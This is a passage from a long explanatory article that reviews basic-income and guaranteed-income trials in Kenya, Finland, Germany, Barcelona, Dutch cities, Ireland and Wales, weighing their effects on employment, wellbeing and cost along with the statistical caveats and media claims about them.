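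The pandemic arrived a few months later. The team phoned households in May and June 2020, during Kenya's strictest lockdown up to then (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*). Most of the new businesses had stayed open, but the extra income from them was gone. In the control group, profits from non-farm businesses had fallen by 71%, according to *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network based at MIT. Some of that drop happens every year in the hungry months before the harvest, and the researchers couldn't separate the seasonal drop from the pandemic's effect.

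Cash still reduced hunger. In the control group, 68% of households had gone hungry in the previous month, and the share was 5 to 11 percentage points lower among recipients. The reduction was largest in the long-term arm, which was still receiving payments. The short-term payments had mostly ended by then, and people in the lump-sum arm, who had done best in 2019, were no longer less depressed than the control group. This is the trial's best evidence that a continuing income provides benefits a single payment can't, although the payments also encouraged people to start the kind of business that suffered in the lockdown.

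Nobody yet knows whether the early growth lasted, and gains from cash sometimes fade. J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households* reports that an earlier GiveDirectly trial in Kenya raised households' consumption by 16% after nine months. That gain had disappeared three years after the payments, though recipients still owned more livestock and furniture. According to GiveDirectly, young people in Uganda who received about $375 each earned more than others for up to four years, but the others had largely caught up by the ninth year. Suri asked Aizenman whether the lump sum's effect would disappear in "year five" or "year six". If it didn't, she said, there would be no need to pay for twelve years.

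GiveDirectly said the researchers planned to survey people again after seven and twelve years. Seven years after the first payments was 2025, but no results from that round had appeared by early December 2026. J-PAL linked only to the short-term findings when it updated its account in August 2025, and GiveDirectly mentioned no newer results in its June 2026 review.

When the seven-year results come out, they may be a better guide to a permanent income than the twelve-year results. By 2029, people in the long-term arm will know that their payments are about to stop, as the short-term group knew in 2019, and they may save more or look for wage work again.

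## The randomised trials in Finland and Germany

The Kenyan payments continue, but two European trials have finished. Finland and Germany already protect people from destitution, so hardly anyone there needed the money for food or basic tools, and researchers mainly wanted to know whether recipients would work more or less. Finland's government gave unemployed people about as much as they were already getting in benefits and let them keep it if they found a job. A German charity gave people who mostly had jobs €1,200 a month on top of their wages.

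### How Finland picked 2,000 people

In May 2015, Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's government promised a basic income trial, for which it set aside €20 million. It originally wanted to include some people with jobs, but Verho and colleagues report that the tax authority said it could not make the necessary changes in time. The government had political reasons to hurry, so it limited the trial to people on the minimum unemployment benefit. Kela, the national social insurance institution, pays this benefit to jobseekers who have worked little recently, have used up their unemployment insurance or never joined an unemployment fund.

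On 15 December 2016, Kela drew 2,000 names by lot from 175,222 people aged 25 to 58. The other 173,222 became the control group. Payments of €560 began on 9 January 2017 and ran for two years. Participation was mandatory, so the results include people who would never have applied to join an experiment. Verho and colleagues measured employment from the official register of job contracts, so their data did not depend on people answering a questionnaire.

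Many of these people had poor job prospects. About a third had only basic schooling, twice the share among Finns of similar age. A quarter had a foreign first language, and 16% had a medical condition that made it harder to find work. They had worked an average of 24 days in 2016.

### Why this was not a test of paying everyone

The €560 was tax-free and roughly matched the minimum benefit after tax, so recipients who stayed out of work had about the same income as before. Those who found a job kept the whole €560, which cut the average participation tax rate for full-time work by 23 percentage points. Recipients also no longer had to look for work or attend programmes to keep the payment.

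The Finnish trial tested whether unemployed people would take jobs if work paid better and no official was checking on them. It could not detect most of what worries critics of a UBI, that extra money leads people to work less. Nobody in the trial started with a steady job to cut back on, whereas a UBI would also pay people like Maya, the nurse, who might use the money to drop a shift. The payment gave unemployed people no more money than before to hold out for a better offer. Finland also left tax rates alone, although a UBI would raise somebody's taxes.

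Even that test was incomplete. For 42% of recipients, the old benefit had been worth more than €560 because it included supplements for children. They could still claim the difference, but only if they followed the ordinary rules for jobseekers. A year into the trial, nearly half of all recipients were still claiming some unemployment benefit.

### Days in work

The table shows how many days a year people spent in jobs without a public subsidy. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if Kela had randomly selected different people, and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

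| Year | Control group | Difference for recipients | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 49.1 days | +1.5 days | 2.0 | −2.3 to +5.4 |
| 2018 | 77.3 days | +6.6 days | 2.7 | +1.3 to +11.9 |

In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance, and earned €9 more over the whole year. The confidence interval for the effect on employment runs from 5% less to 11% more. The main measure leaves out very low-paid jobs. When Verho and colleagues included them, the difference in days worked grew to 3.3, which could still be chance.

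A Canadian trial in the 1990s gave reason to expect a larger rise in employment. It topped up the pay of people who left welfare for full-time work, and if the Finns had responded as strongly to the better reward, their employment would have risen by about 25%. But the Canadian trial mostly involved single mothers, and it paid the most to those who took low-paid full-time jobs. A Finn had to earn at least €1,700 a month to gain the full €560, and many recipients probably could not have found a job that paid that much.

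Recipients also made little use of their freedom to ignore the employment office. In 2017, about two-thirds of them drew up an employment plan with a caseworker, and on average they spent 97 days in programmes such as training and work practice, only 12.5 fewer than the control group. Verho and colleagues think money explains this, since supplements and expenses added almost 14% to the average participant's benefit. Economists had worried that a better reward for work and the end of job-search duties might have opposite effects and cancel out. That seems unlikely if most people kept doing what the old rules required. But for the same reason, the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if people did stop dealing with the employment office.

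### The reform in the middle of the trial

In January 2018, the Finnish government introduced the activation model. If someone on unemployment benefit had neither worked for 18 hours nor spent five days in an employment programme over three months, their benefit fell by 4.65% for the next three months. The rules applied in full to the control group, but for basic income recipients the cut applied only to any supplement they claimed on top of their €560.

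That year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group, a gain of 8.6% that is unlikely to be due to chance. The lottery still made the groups comparable, but the difference between them now reflects both the basic income and the benefit reform. If the threat of losing benefit pushed people in the control group into jobs, the basic income alone would have had a larger effect than 6.6 days. If it pushed them into courses that kept them from working, the basic income's effect would have been smaller. News coverage of the reform may also have reminded recipients how much of their pay they could keep. Or the payment may have needed a year to work, because people with few qualifications take a long time to find jobs. The data can't separate these explanations.

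*Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), published by Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, reports a headline gain of six days of employment from November 2017 to October 2018, the period the evaluators had chosen in advance. Ten of those twelve months fell after the reform, so this figure has the same problem as the second-year estimate.

The ministry also reported that employment had improved in both years among recipients with children, but warned that results for smaller groups were uncertain. Verho and colleagues found no significant effect for any of these groups in the first year. The family types whose financial gain from working had increased most tended to respond least, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

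### A happier group, or happier respondents

Shortly before the payments ended, interviewers phoned people in both groups. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives and reported less mental strain, depression and loneliness. They felt more secure financially and had more trust in other people and in public institutions. They also rated their own memory and concentration more highly.

However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the phone survey. The lottery made the two groups alike, but it could not ensure that those who answered were still comparable. Suppose that half of each group is content with life. In the control group, 20% of both the contented and the discontented answer. Among recipients, 40% of the contented answer because they feel grateful, but only 22% of the discontented do. The response rates would be the same as in the real survey, but 65%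 of the recipients who answered would be content, against 50% of the control group members who answered. The survey would show a 15-point gap even though the payment had no effect on contentment.

Minna Ylikännö, who led the research team at Kela, said the study could not establish with certainty that the basic income caused the improvement. She added that trials elsewhere had found similar gains. Researchers interviewed 81 recipients at length. Some had started volunteering or looking after relatives, while others felt pressure to find a job because they had the payment. Helena Blomberg-Kroll of the University of Helsinki concluded that the money made active people more active but did not solve the problems of people whose lives were already difficult.

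### What people made of the Finnish results

Supporters saw the results as a success. Lehto, writing for the campaign network Unconditional Basic Income Europe (UBIE), said the basic income had done more for employment than the activation model. Anthony Painter of the Royal Society of Arts said in Big Issue, a British magazine, that the effect on employment, "if anything", was positive.

Painter's statement fits the data. A loss of more than about two days' work a year is unlikely, and the second-year result is clearly positive. But it doesn't address the fear that workers would quit, because the recipients had no jobs to quit. Lehto's claim is harder to defend. In 2018, recipients worked more than a control group that faced the activation model in full, but by then they had received the basic income for a year. The trial didn't compare the activation model with the old rules, so it can't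 show whether the model raised or lowered employment in the control group.

The evaluators were more sceptical. Kari Hämäläinen, one of the economists who studied the employment data, took the small effects to mean that some of these people were out of work for reasons other than bureaucracy or money. That is convincing for people with little schooling or poor health, but it applies less to people like Tom, who has professional skills and has only just lost his job. *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Kangas, Jauhiainen and colleagues, 2020) describes a public survey in which 46% of respondents agreed at least partly that Finland should introduce a basic income.

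### From two million Germans to 107

Campaigners raised the money for the German trial. Michael Bohmeyer founded the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") in 2014, after he left a start-up that kept paying him about €1,000 a month as a part-owner. The charity collects donations and gives them away by lottery as year-long basic incomes. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) ran the trial with several universities. Around 140,000 donors financed it, according to DIW's *Basic Income Pilot Project*.

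The charity and DIW invited applications on 18 August 2020. By 10 December, 2,048,370 people had filled in a short online form. Bernhard and colleagues describe how the project narrowed this pool to 107 recipients.

The charity required participants to be aged 21 to 40, live alone, have no dependent children and take home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. People on benefits for long-term unemployment could not take part. From those who qualified, the charity invited 20,000 to a longer survey, half of them in favour of a UBI and half against. It chose them to resemble the eligible German population in characteristics such as age, gender and education, but the researchers do not know exactly how.

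After the survey, 8,971 of the 20,000 remained. The rest did not finish it, would not let the researchers share their data, left important questions blank, or no longer met the conditions, perhaps because they had moved in with a partner.

A computer then sorted the 8,971 people into blocks of 32 who were as alike as possible on 28 characteristics, including income, savings, working hours, health and political views. For each characteristic, the method divides the difference between two people by how much people usually differ. If incomes typically vary by €400, two people whose incomes are €400 apart are one unit apart. The method also avoids double-counting characteristics that overlap, such as savings and wealth.

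The researchers discarded blocks whose members differed too much from one another, which left 273 blocks. The charity could pay for only 53, so the researchers selected 53 that together matched eligible applicants on gender, education and income. Within each block, two people drawn by lot received the money and the others joined the control group. One block had a third recipient because the budget covered 107 people. After a few withdrawals and replacements, the trial had 107 recipients and 1,580 people in the control group.

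Payments began in June 2021 and lasted three years. They came on top of an average take-home income of about €1,900 and raised each recipient's income by 46% to 110%. Recipients had to complete six surveys but could spend the money as they liked.

Participants had to live alone so that they wouldn't need to negotiate with a partner over the money. The trial excluded long-term unemployed people because they would have lost up to the same amount in benefits, so the charity's payment would have made little difference to them. But the conditions also excluded parents, couples, older workers and anyone on a high salary, and hardly anyone in the Finnish trial would have qualified.

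### Still employed, but fewer full-time

Data on employment and pay came from employers' reports to the social security system, which leave out civil servants. These covered 99 recipients and 1,278 members of the control group who had agreed to have their data linked. Data on working hours, training and job search came from surveys. Between 80% and 90% of participants answered each survey, a much higher rate than in Finland.

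Bernhard and colleagues calculated each person's change since before the payments and compared people within the same block:

effect = average over the 53 blocks of (recipients' average change − control group's average change)

If a recipient's pay rises by €100 a month while similar people in the block gain €200, the block contributes −€100. This removes much of the variation from comparing, say, a well-paid engineer with a trainee. The table gives the main results. The last two rows compare levels instead of changes because the first survey did not include those questions.

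| Measure | Difference for recipients | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | −0.3 points | 2.5 | −5.2 to +4.6 |
| Employed full-time | −5.1 points | 2.7 | −10.4 to +0.2 |
| Employed part-time | +3.0 points | 3.1 | −3.1 to +9.1 |
| Hours worked per week | −1.35 | 1.02 | −3.3 to +0.6 |
| Tax and insurance revenue, less benefits, per month | −€94 | €67 | −€225 to +€37 |
| Working for a new employer | −4.0 points | 3.3 | −10.5 to +2.5 |
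| In training or education | +2.6 points | 2.7 | −2.7 to +7.9 |
| Job applications in the last six months | −0.54 | 0.21 | −0.95 to −0.12 |
| Hours per week looking for another job | −0.35 | 0.14 | −0.63 to −0.08 |

Recipients were about as likely to be employed as the control group, and a fall in employment of more than about five percentage points is unlikely. The survey and the records both show this. The two groups also claimed similar amounts of unemployment benefit.

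The best estimate from the full-time figure is that five in every hundred recipients moved from full-time work to part-time work or very small jobs. If those five went from 40 hours a week to 20, average hours across the hundred would fall by one, close to the survey's 1.35-hour drop. So most recipients probably kept the same hours, while a few cut theirs substantially.

This is consistent with the American trials of the 1970s, in which people worked about 1% less for each 10% of extra income. The payment raised the average recipient's income by about 60%, which at that rate would reduce a 38-hour week by a little over two hours. The German interval includes both that reduction and zero.

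The reductions in tax and insurance revenue were larger between the seventh and twenty-fourth months than near the beginning or the end. Bernhard and colleagues think people may have needed time to change jobs or hours and then prepared for the payments to stop. If so, a permanent income could have a longer-lasting effect than these three-year averages suggest. Recipients also saved about a third of the money, as people would if they wanted it to last more than three years.

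On average, the government received €94 a month less revenue per recipient, about 8% of the €1,200 payment. If the state had funded the payment, each euro would have cost it about €1.08, with an interval from slightly under €1 to about €1.19. Even the upper figure is modest, though it leaves out the effect of higher taxes.

Recipients looked for new jobs less than the control group did, sending about one application every six months compared with 1.5 in the control group. In job-search theory, an unconditional payment can make people choosier about offers, but recipients showed little sign of this. The lowest wage they said they would accept was €73 a month below the control group's figure, a difference well within chance. The job-search result is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When the researchers randomly reassigned the payments within blocks many times, about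 5% of the reassignments produced a gap as large as the real one.

The evidence on training is weaker still. The share of people in training or education fell by 2.9 percentage points among recipients and 5.5 in the control group. Participants were young, and many were finishing their courses. The payment may have helped some of them stay in education longer, but these figures do not show many people going back to college.

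The trial found no clear sign that employers took part of recipients' money by paying them less. Recipients and the control group both said they would quit after a pay cut of roughly 11%.

### Better mental health, and for how long

The effects on mental health were much clearer. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores before the trial, with a standard error of 0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 62% of it. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and sense of purpose by 0.25.

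Recipients reported sleeping between 1.2 and 2.5 hours more a week and spending 1.3 hours more with friends. They gave 7% to 8% of the money to charity, family or friends. Their satisfaction with their income rose sharply at first, but about half of that gain had disappeared by the end of the payments. Their satisfaction with work barely changed in the first 18 months but improved in the next 18.

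The overall gain in wellbeing was almost as large 18 months after the last payment as it had been during the trial. Bohmann and colleagues think the money helped people establish habits, such as better sleep, that they could keep without it. Savings may also be part of the reason, since a third of €1,200 a month adds up to more than €14,000 over three years.

The German wellbeing results are self-reported, and everyone knew who had received the money. Part of the gap in life satisfaction arose because the control group's fell during the trial. Inflation, the pandemic or disappointment at losing the lottery could have caused that fall, though Bohmann and colleagues argue that disappointment is unlikely to explain the results. They planned to check stress by measuring the hormone cortisol in hair, but too few people provided samples. Even so, the wellbeing evidence is stronger than Finland's,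 because far more participants answered and the researchers could compare each person's answers with their answers from before the payments.

### "They kept working"

*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), DIW's summary for a German audience, accurately reported that recipients did not withdraw from the labour market and did not significantly reduce their hours. In statistics, "not significantly" means that the data do not rule out zero change, but most newspaper readers would take it to mean that hours fell little or not at all.

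Later accounts of the study left out the qualification. The German broadcaster DW's *Free money* (2025) reported that recipients kept working an average of 40 hours a week, "dispelling the myth" that a basic income makes people lazy. WU Vienna, one of the universities involved, announced that the study "debunks" the stereotype of lazy free riders. UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth* made the same claim in its title.

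Recipients did work roughly 40 hours a week during the trial, but that figure alone doesn't show the effect of the payments. Their average rose by 1.4 hours, from about 38 to about 39, while the control group's rose by 2.8, from about 37 to about 40. Recipients therefore probably worked less than they would have without the money. The project's website, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, reports an average of one hour less paid work and more than five extra hours a week for friends, sleep and exercise. At least four of those hours must have come from something other than work, unless recipients overstated their gains.

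The public summary is right about quitting but too confident about hours. The best estimate is a reduction of 1.35 hours a week, or about eight working days a year. The data support the conclusion that few people gave up their jobs and that some may have reduced their hours, but not the claim that "recipients did not work less".

The claim about changing jobs has a bigger problem, because it conflicts with the social security records. According to the website, a significantly higher share of recipients than of the control group changed jobs, mostly in the first 18 months. DW repeated this and suggested that the payment gave people the security to move. But in the records, recipients were four percentage points less likely to be working for a new employer, a difference that could be due to chance, and Bernhard and colleagues reported no effect on job changes. The survey may have counted moves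 that the records miss, such as a new post with the same employer or a switch to self-employment, though the self-employed share hardly differed between the groups. Until someone reconciles the two sources, the records are the safer guide, because employers have no reason to report job changes differently for people with a basic income.

A documentary series that DW covered shows why the claim appeals to people. It follows five recipients, including Sergej, who trained as a yoga teacher, and Julietta, who left a job in a call centre. The charity paid 15 people in addition to the 107 because they were willing to talk to journalists. The researchers excluded these 15 from the analysis because publicity might affect their answers. If the five came from this group, they aren't in the results. Their stories may be true, but some people in the control group probably left call centres too.

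Klara Simon, who heads Mein Grundeinkommen, called basic income "a social springboard". The trial partly supports this, as recipients were happier, saved more and eventually liked their work better. But it did not establish that they earned more, studied more or started more businesses. In the survey, their take-home pay was an estimated €98 a month lower than it would otherwise have been, with an uncertainty interval that only just reaches zero.

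Critics had less evidence to draw on. Before the German results appeared, the German Economic Institute (IW), a research institute close to employers, argued in *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen* (2024) that the large American trial linked to Sam Altman had more than justified criticism of unconditional payments. The German trial neither confirms nor refutes that. Hours worked fell, as critics predicted, but there is no sign of the mass withdrawal from work that opponents of a UBI often describe. The economist Friedrich Breyer's *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether such experiments make sense at all.

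The charity calculates that a national basic income would leave 83% of Germans with more money and 7% about where they are, while the top 10% of earners paid for it. The trial included nobody from that top 10%, so its results can't show whether high earners would work less or move abroad if they had to finance everyone else's €1,200. The charity hopes to include groups that better represent society in future, according to CNN (2025).

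## Guaranteed income schemes in Barcelona, the Dutch cities, Ireland and Wales

The German trial left out parents and people on long-term benefits. Barcelona paid mostly parents, many of them without work, and the payments clearly reduced employment. Dutch cities have also run schemes for benefit claimants, Ireland for artists, and Wales for young people leaving care.

### Barcelona's top-up for poor families

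From December 2017 to October 2019, Barcelona's city council ran the B-MINCOME programme in ten of its poorest neighbourhoods. It paid each household the difference between its income and the amount the city calculated it needed to live on. *Basic Income at Municipal Level* (Riutort, Laín and Julià, 2023) gives the formula. For basic needs, the city allowed €402 a month for the first adult and €148 for each additional person. For housing, it allowed €260 for the first person, €110 for the second and €40 for each one after that. A family of four therefore needed €846 + €450 = €1,296 a month, and if its income was €800, the city paid €496.

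To qualify, a household needed a file with the city's social services, at least two years' residence, a member aged 25 to 60, and a low income with few assets. The city invited 4,305 households that looked eligible from its records. Of these, 2,339 applied and 1,518 qualified. A public lottery gave about 1,000 of them a place in the programme and put 378 in the control group, with the rest in reserve. Before the payments, the average participating household had four members and about €400 a month. Nearly three-quarters of the main recipients were women.

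*The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos, 2025) is the most complete evaluation. It covers 822 of the paid households and excludes 174 that the lottery had assigned to a job-training or home-renovation plan, because the city had trouble running those plans. The households that received money got an average of €492 a month.

Three months before the payments ended, 47% of main recipients in the control group had a job. The share was 10.2 percentage points lower in the paid group, a reduction of 22%, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 16.9 points. About two-thirds of the loss was in full-time jobs. The chance that a household had at least one person in work fell by 14%, so other family members did not make up for the jobs the main recipients gave up or never took.

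About 80% of the paid group answered the final survey, against 65% of the control group, which could have distorted the comparison. But Verlaat and colleagues also checked social security records, which covered 97% of main recipients, and found a fall of 11 points. The researchers did not register an analysis plan in advance, and two of the three joined after the trial had begun. The records also miss informal work, which recipients had good reason to hide because the programme reduced payments as income rose. Ballart (2024), in *El experimento B-Mincome de Barcelona*, reports that many participants had to return to the informal labour market when the payments stopped, so some of them had probably left it while they were being paid.

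### Keeping none or most of each euro

The lottery also determined how quickly a household's payment fell as its income rose. Under full withdrawal, each extra euro of income reduced the payment by a euro. Under partial withdrawal, the payment fell by 25 cents for each of the first 250 euros and by 35 cents for each euro after that.

The table shows how much someone whose household receives €490 would gain by taking a full-time job at the minimum wage, which was €1,050 a month by the end of the programme. It also shows how many main recipients in each group had a job, according to social security records.

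| | Control group | Partial withdrawal | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment before taking the job | €0 | €490 | €490 |
| Payment after taking the job | €0 | €148 | €0 |
| Gain in monthly income from the job | €1,050 | €708 | €560 |
| Participation tax rate | 0% | 33% | 47% |
| Main recipients with a job | 46% | 38% | 30% |

The gap between the two versions was 7.7 points in the records, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was smaller and not statistically significant in the survey. Verlaat and colleagues estimate that, because people worked less, each euro of benefit cost the government an extra 34 cents under full withdrawal and 12 cents under partial withdrawal. The German figure was about 8 cents.

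The partial-withdrawal version is the closest any of these European trials came to a UBI with taxes to pay for it. If a government gave this household €490 a month whatever it earned, and taxed its first €250 of monthly earnings at 25% and the rest at 35%, the household would have the same income as under partial withdrawal until it earned €1,471 a month. Even under these fairly mild terms, employment fell by about eight percentage points. Campaigners who cite Finland and Germany as proof that people keep working also have to explain this result.

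Differences in design help reconcile the three trials' results. Finland's trial left people's income about the same and raised the reward for taking a job. Germany's gave people much more money and left the reward for work unchanged. Barcelona's gave people more money and reduced the reward for work, so both the income effect and the substitution effect pushed recipients towards working less.

The participants also differed. Verlaat and colleagues estimate that each additional €100 a month lowered the chance of having a job by about one percentage point, separately from the effect of withdrawal. At that rate, the German payment of €1,200 would have cut employment by 12 points, and the German data rule out a fall anywhere near that large. Single Germans with steady jobs probably had less reason to stop working than mothers with several children and badly paid work. In Barcelona, the fall in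 work seems to have been mainly among women and parents, which would fit people swapping paid work for childcare. This evidence is tentative because the pattern for parents appeared in the records but not in the survey.

The effect also continued after the payments stopped. The paid group was still less likely to work in the months after October 2019, and the gap narrowed only towards April 2020, when the data end and Spain was in lockdown. This suggests that people were not simply taking time off while they could afford it, since most would then have wanted to go back to work straight away. Some may have found that employers no longer wanted them, or social workers may have helped them claim other benefits. Ramos (2025), in *Mid-term effects on employment and children's education of a guaranteed income programme*, describes a follow-up of the same families five years after the programme,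 but the follow-up has no results yet.

### Did required activities help?

Some households received only money, while others also had a place in one of four plans: job training followed by a twelve-month public job, help with starting a cooperative or similar business, community projects, or a grant to renovate a room for renting out. The city meant to make attendance compulsory for some participants and optional for others.

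Requiring people to attend raised attendance more in the business plan than in the training plan. In the business plan, 79% of those required to attend did so, compared with 39% of those who could choose, according to Riutort and colleagues. In the training plan the shares were 79% and 72%. But Verlaat and colleagues concluded that the city did not enforce the requirement, so they treated every plan as optional. The trial therefore can't show what a strictly enforced requirement would have done. In their analysis, people with a place in the community or business plan were 3.8 percentage points less likely to work than people who received only money, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

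Riutort and colleagues say the programme slightly reduced labour market participation, and they blame a "lock-in effect" in which people busy with activities have less time to look for a job. That can't be the main explanation, because the largest fall in the records, 16.8 points, was among people who got money under full withdrawal and had no activities to attend. A 22% reduction is also hard to describe as slight.

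Barcelona City Council's *Social incomes for the most vulnerable lead to greater satisfaction* (2021) reports that the evaluation could not confirm an improvement in people's prospects of finding work, which a reader would take to mean no change. But Ballart's teaching case, published three years later and based on a survey from the end of the first year, lists lower employment among the results.

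The money achieved much of what the council wanted. Families went hungry less often, had fewer serious shortages and were more satisfied with their lives. The risk of mental illness was nine points lower after one year, but this improvement had disappeared by the second. Riutort and colleagues suggest that people were dreading the end of the payments by then.

### Looser rules in six Dutch cities

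The Dutch trials changed the rules attached to a benefit but not its amount. Dutch municipalities pay social assistance, roughly €1,000 a month for a single person at the time, to people with no other means of support, and expect most of them to look for work. From October 2017 to the end of 2019, Deventer, Groningen, Nijmegen, Tilburg, Utrecht and Wageningen tried other approaches under an experimental clause in the national Participation Act. Some claimants no longer had to seek work, some got more intensive help, and some could keep more of what they earned.

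Claimants could decline to take part, and 890 of the 6,551 people Groningen invited joined. Utrecht University's *Better welfare benefits through more autonomy, positive attention and wider earning opportunities* describes how Utrecht randomly assigned its volunteers to groups, including a control group that stayed under the ordinary rules. Another group did not have to find or accept paid work.

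The Dutch government asked CPB, its economic research bureau, to evaluate the trials. CPB's report, *Evaluation experiments for social assistance benefit recipients* (de Boer, Bolhaar and colleagues, 2020), found that freeing people from their obligations did not make them less likely to leave social assistance for a job. More help with job searching, or more freedom to earn, sometimes led more people into part-time work. In many cities the results were very uncertain.

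The Dutch result is evidence against the fear that people on benefits look for work only because an official makes them. The Finnish trial had a similar result, but most of its recipients still dealt with the employment office. The Dutch recipients received the same benefit as before, so their result doesn't show what they would have done with more money.

The figures vary a lot between cities. CPB's *Lessen na bijstandsexperimenten* reports that in two of Utrecht's trial groups, 24% and 22% of participants worked at least 12 hours a week after the experiment, against 15% of the control group. In Wageningen, 12% of participants in one group worked at least 27 hours, against 21% of the control group. Neither city's result means much alone, because six cities with three trial groups each would produce 18 comparisons, and about one of them would look statistically significant by luck even if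 none of the changes had any effect. The later figures also date from the pandemic, so CPB's *Vervolgonderzoek experimenten Participatiewet* advises caution with them.

Combining the six trials would have helped, but *Experimenten Participatiewet* explains that the cities' designs differed too much for that, even though all six used the same questionnaire. CPB advised testing fewer changes at once in future experiments.

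Newer evidence supports letting people keep more of their earnings. *Incentivizing social assistant recipients* (2026) uses records from January 2020 to April 2023 to study Amsterdam and Rotterdam, which allowed this on a larger scale. Employment and hours both rose. The cities did not use a lottery, so the result depends on comparing changes in work there with changes in places without the more generous rule. The direction matches Barcelona, where people who kept more of each euro they earned worked more than those who kept none.

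### Ireland's artists

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, about €1,400 a month, from 2022 to 2025. Applicants had to show that they worked professionally in the arts, and the government drew the recipients at random from those who qualified. Every six months, researchers surveyed the recipients and a comparison group of 996 artists who did not get the payments.

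After a year, recipients were spending eight hours a week more on their art than the control group and investing €550 a month more in their practice, according to the Government of Ireland. By the second year the difference in hours had grown to 11, according to Novara Media's *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025). Recipients did 3.5 fewer hours of other work and had finished 3.9 more pieces in the previous six months.

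Whether recipients worked less depends on what counts as work. They worked 7.5 hours a week more than the control group if painting in a studio counts, but 3.5 hours less if only jobs such as café shifts or teaching count. Their choice was close to the one Tom, the copywriter, faced between a call centre and a theatre, and they chose art. The effect on tax revenue depends partly on how many of the extra hours earned any money. Fewer than a third of recipients reported that they were better able to live from art alone.

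Novara Media, a left-wing outlet, calls the results "conclusive". They come from people describing their own working week, and artists who hoped the scheme would continue had an obvious reason to describe a productive one. The lottery does nothing to remove that problem. I would still expect the direction to be right, because a payment of €325 a week makes it much easier to turn down a shift. -

The scheme's cost-benefit study has had more attention than the figures on hours. Alma Economics, a consultancy, produced the study for the government. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports that society received €1.39 for each euro of public money. The gross cost was €105 million, which extra tax and lower welfare spending reduced to just under €72 million. Dividing the benefits of about €100 million by this net cost gives 1.39.

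According to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* (2025), almost €80 million of those benefits are improvements in the artists' psychological wellbeing, converted into money. Another €16.9 million is the value of the art to audiences, based on estimates of what people would be willing to pay to take part in culture, so neither amount is cash that anyone received.

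The wellbeing figure is about €13,000 a year for each artist, not far below the €16,900 each was paid. Without it, the benefits would be roughly €20 million, or 28 cents per euro. The scheme would break even if wellbeing were worth about €52 million, so it would still do so if the estimate were cut by a third. Counting wellbeing is reasonable because improving people's lives is one purpose of public spending. But cash for many other struggling groups would probably also look good by this method, so the ratio is a weak argument for choosing artists.

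In autumn 2025 the Irish government announced that the scheme would become permanent. Smithsonian magazine quotes Patrick O'Donovan, the culture minister, as saying that it "must be made future-proof and sustainable". The government still decides how many places to fund and for how long, so a permanent scheme doesn't guarantee any artist a permanent income. Campaigners had hoped for a larger expansion than ministers seemed willing to promise.

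### Young people leaving care in Wales

Wales offered £1,600 a month before tax for two years to everyone leaving the care system who turned 18 between 1 July 2022 and 30 June 2023 (Wales 247, 2023). After tax, that was £1,280. The Welsh Government counted 644 recipients, 97% of those eligible, and payments ended in mid-2025.

Because almost everyone was in the programme, there were no lottery losers to use as a control group. The evaluators will instead compare recipients with care leavers in Wales who turned 18 after the scheme had closed, and with care leavers in England, as they explain in The MJ, a magazine for local government.

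The two comparison groups have different weaknesses. Welsh care leavers who turned 18 later than the recipients grew up under the same system but looked for their first jobs in a different year. English care leavers reached 18 at the same time but had different public services around them. To account for these differences, Westlake, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *The basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation*, plan to use difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time instead of levels.

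In an invented example, 40% of Welsh care leavers had a job at 20 before the scheme, and 44% of English ones did. Among those who turned 18 during the scheme, the shares are 41% in Wales and 48% in England. Recipients in Wales are seven points behind, but they were already four points behind, so the method puts the effect of the payment at minus three points:

effect = (41 − 40) − (48 − 44) = −3

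This is right only if Welsh employment would otherwise have risen by the same four points as English employment. If a large employer had closed in south Wales that year, the method would count the lost jobs as an effect of the basic income.

No estimate of the Welsh pilot's effect on work exists yet. The latest report, *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation* (Bezeczky, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews and focus groups with young people. Most thought the amount was about right, according to the Welsh Government's (2026) summary. They said it had covered basic needs, paid for new hobbies and given them some financial security. One compared the end of the payments to "taking someone's comfort away from them, like a blanket or something". The interviews are good evidence of how recipients felt about the money, but they can't show whether it made them more or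 less likely to find work. The evaluation continues into 2027 and will include a comparison of costs and benefits.

A fall in employment would be hard to interpret when the figures are published, because an 18-year-old who uses the money to stay at college has stopped earning for a reason most governments would welcome. The education results will therefore matter as much as the employment results.

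### Which parts of a UBI they tested

| Scheme | Who received what | Comparison group | Result for work | Feature of a UBI it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, 2017–2019 | Poor households, about €490 a month for 23 months | Households that lost a lottery | Main recipients 22% less likely to work | A secure minimum income with no duty to work | Payment to each individual, and to people who aren't poor |
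| Dutch cities, 2017–2019 | Benefit claimants, their usual benefit under looser rules | Claimants under the ordinary rules | No fall in job-finding without work duties; more part-time work in some groups | The absence of a work requirement | Extra money, and people who already have jobs |
| Ireland, 2022–2025 | Artists, €325 a week for three years | 996 artists without the payment | 11 more hours of art a week, 3.5 fewer of other work | An individual income on top of earnings | Everyone outside the arts |
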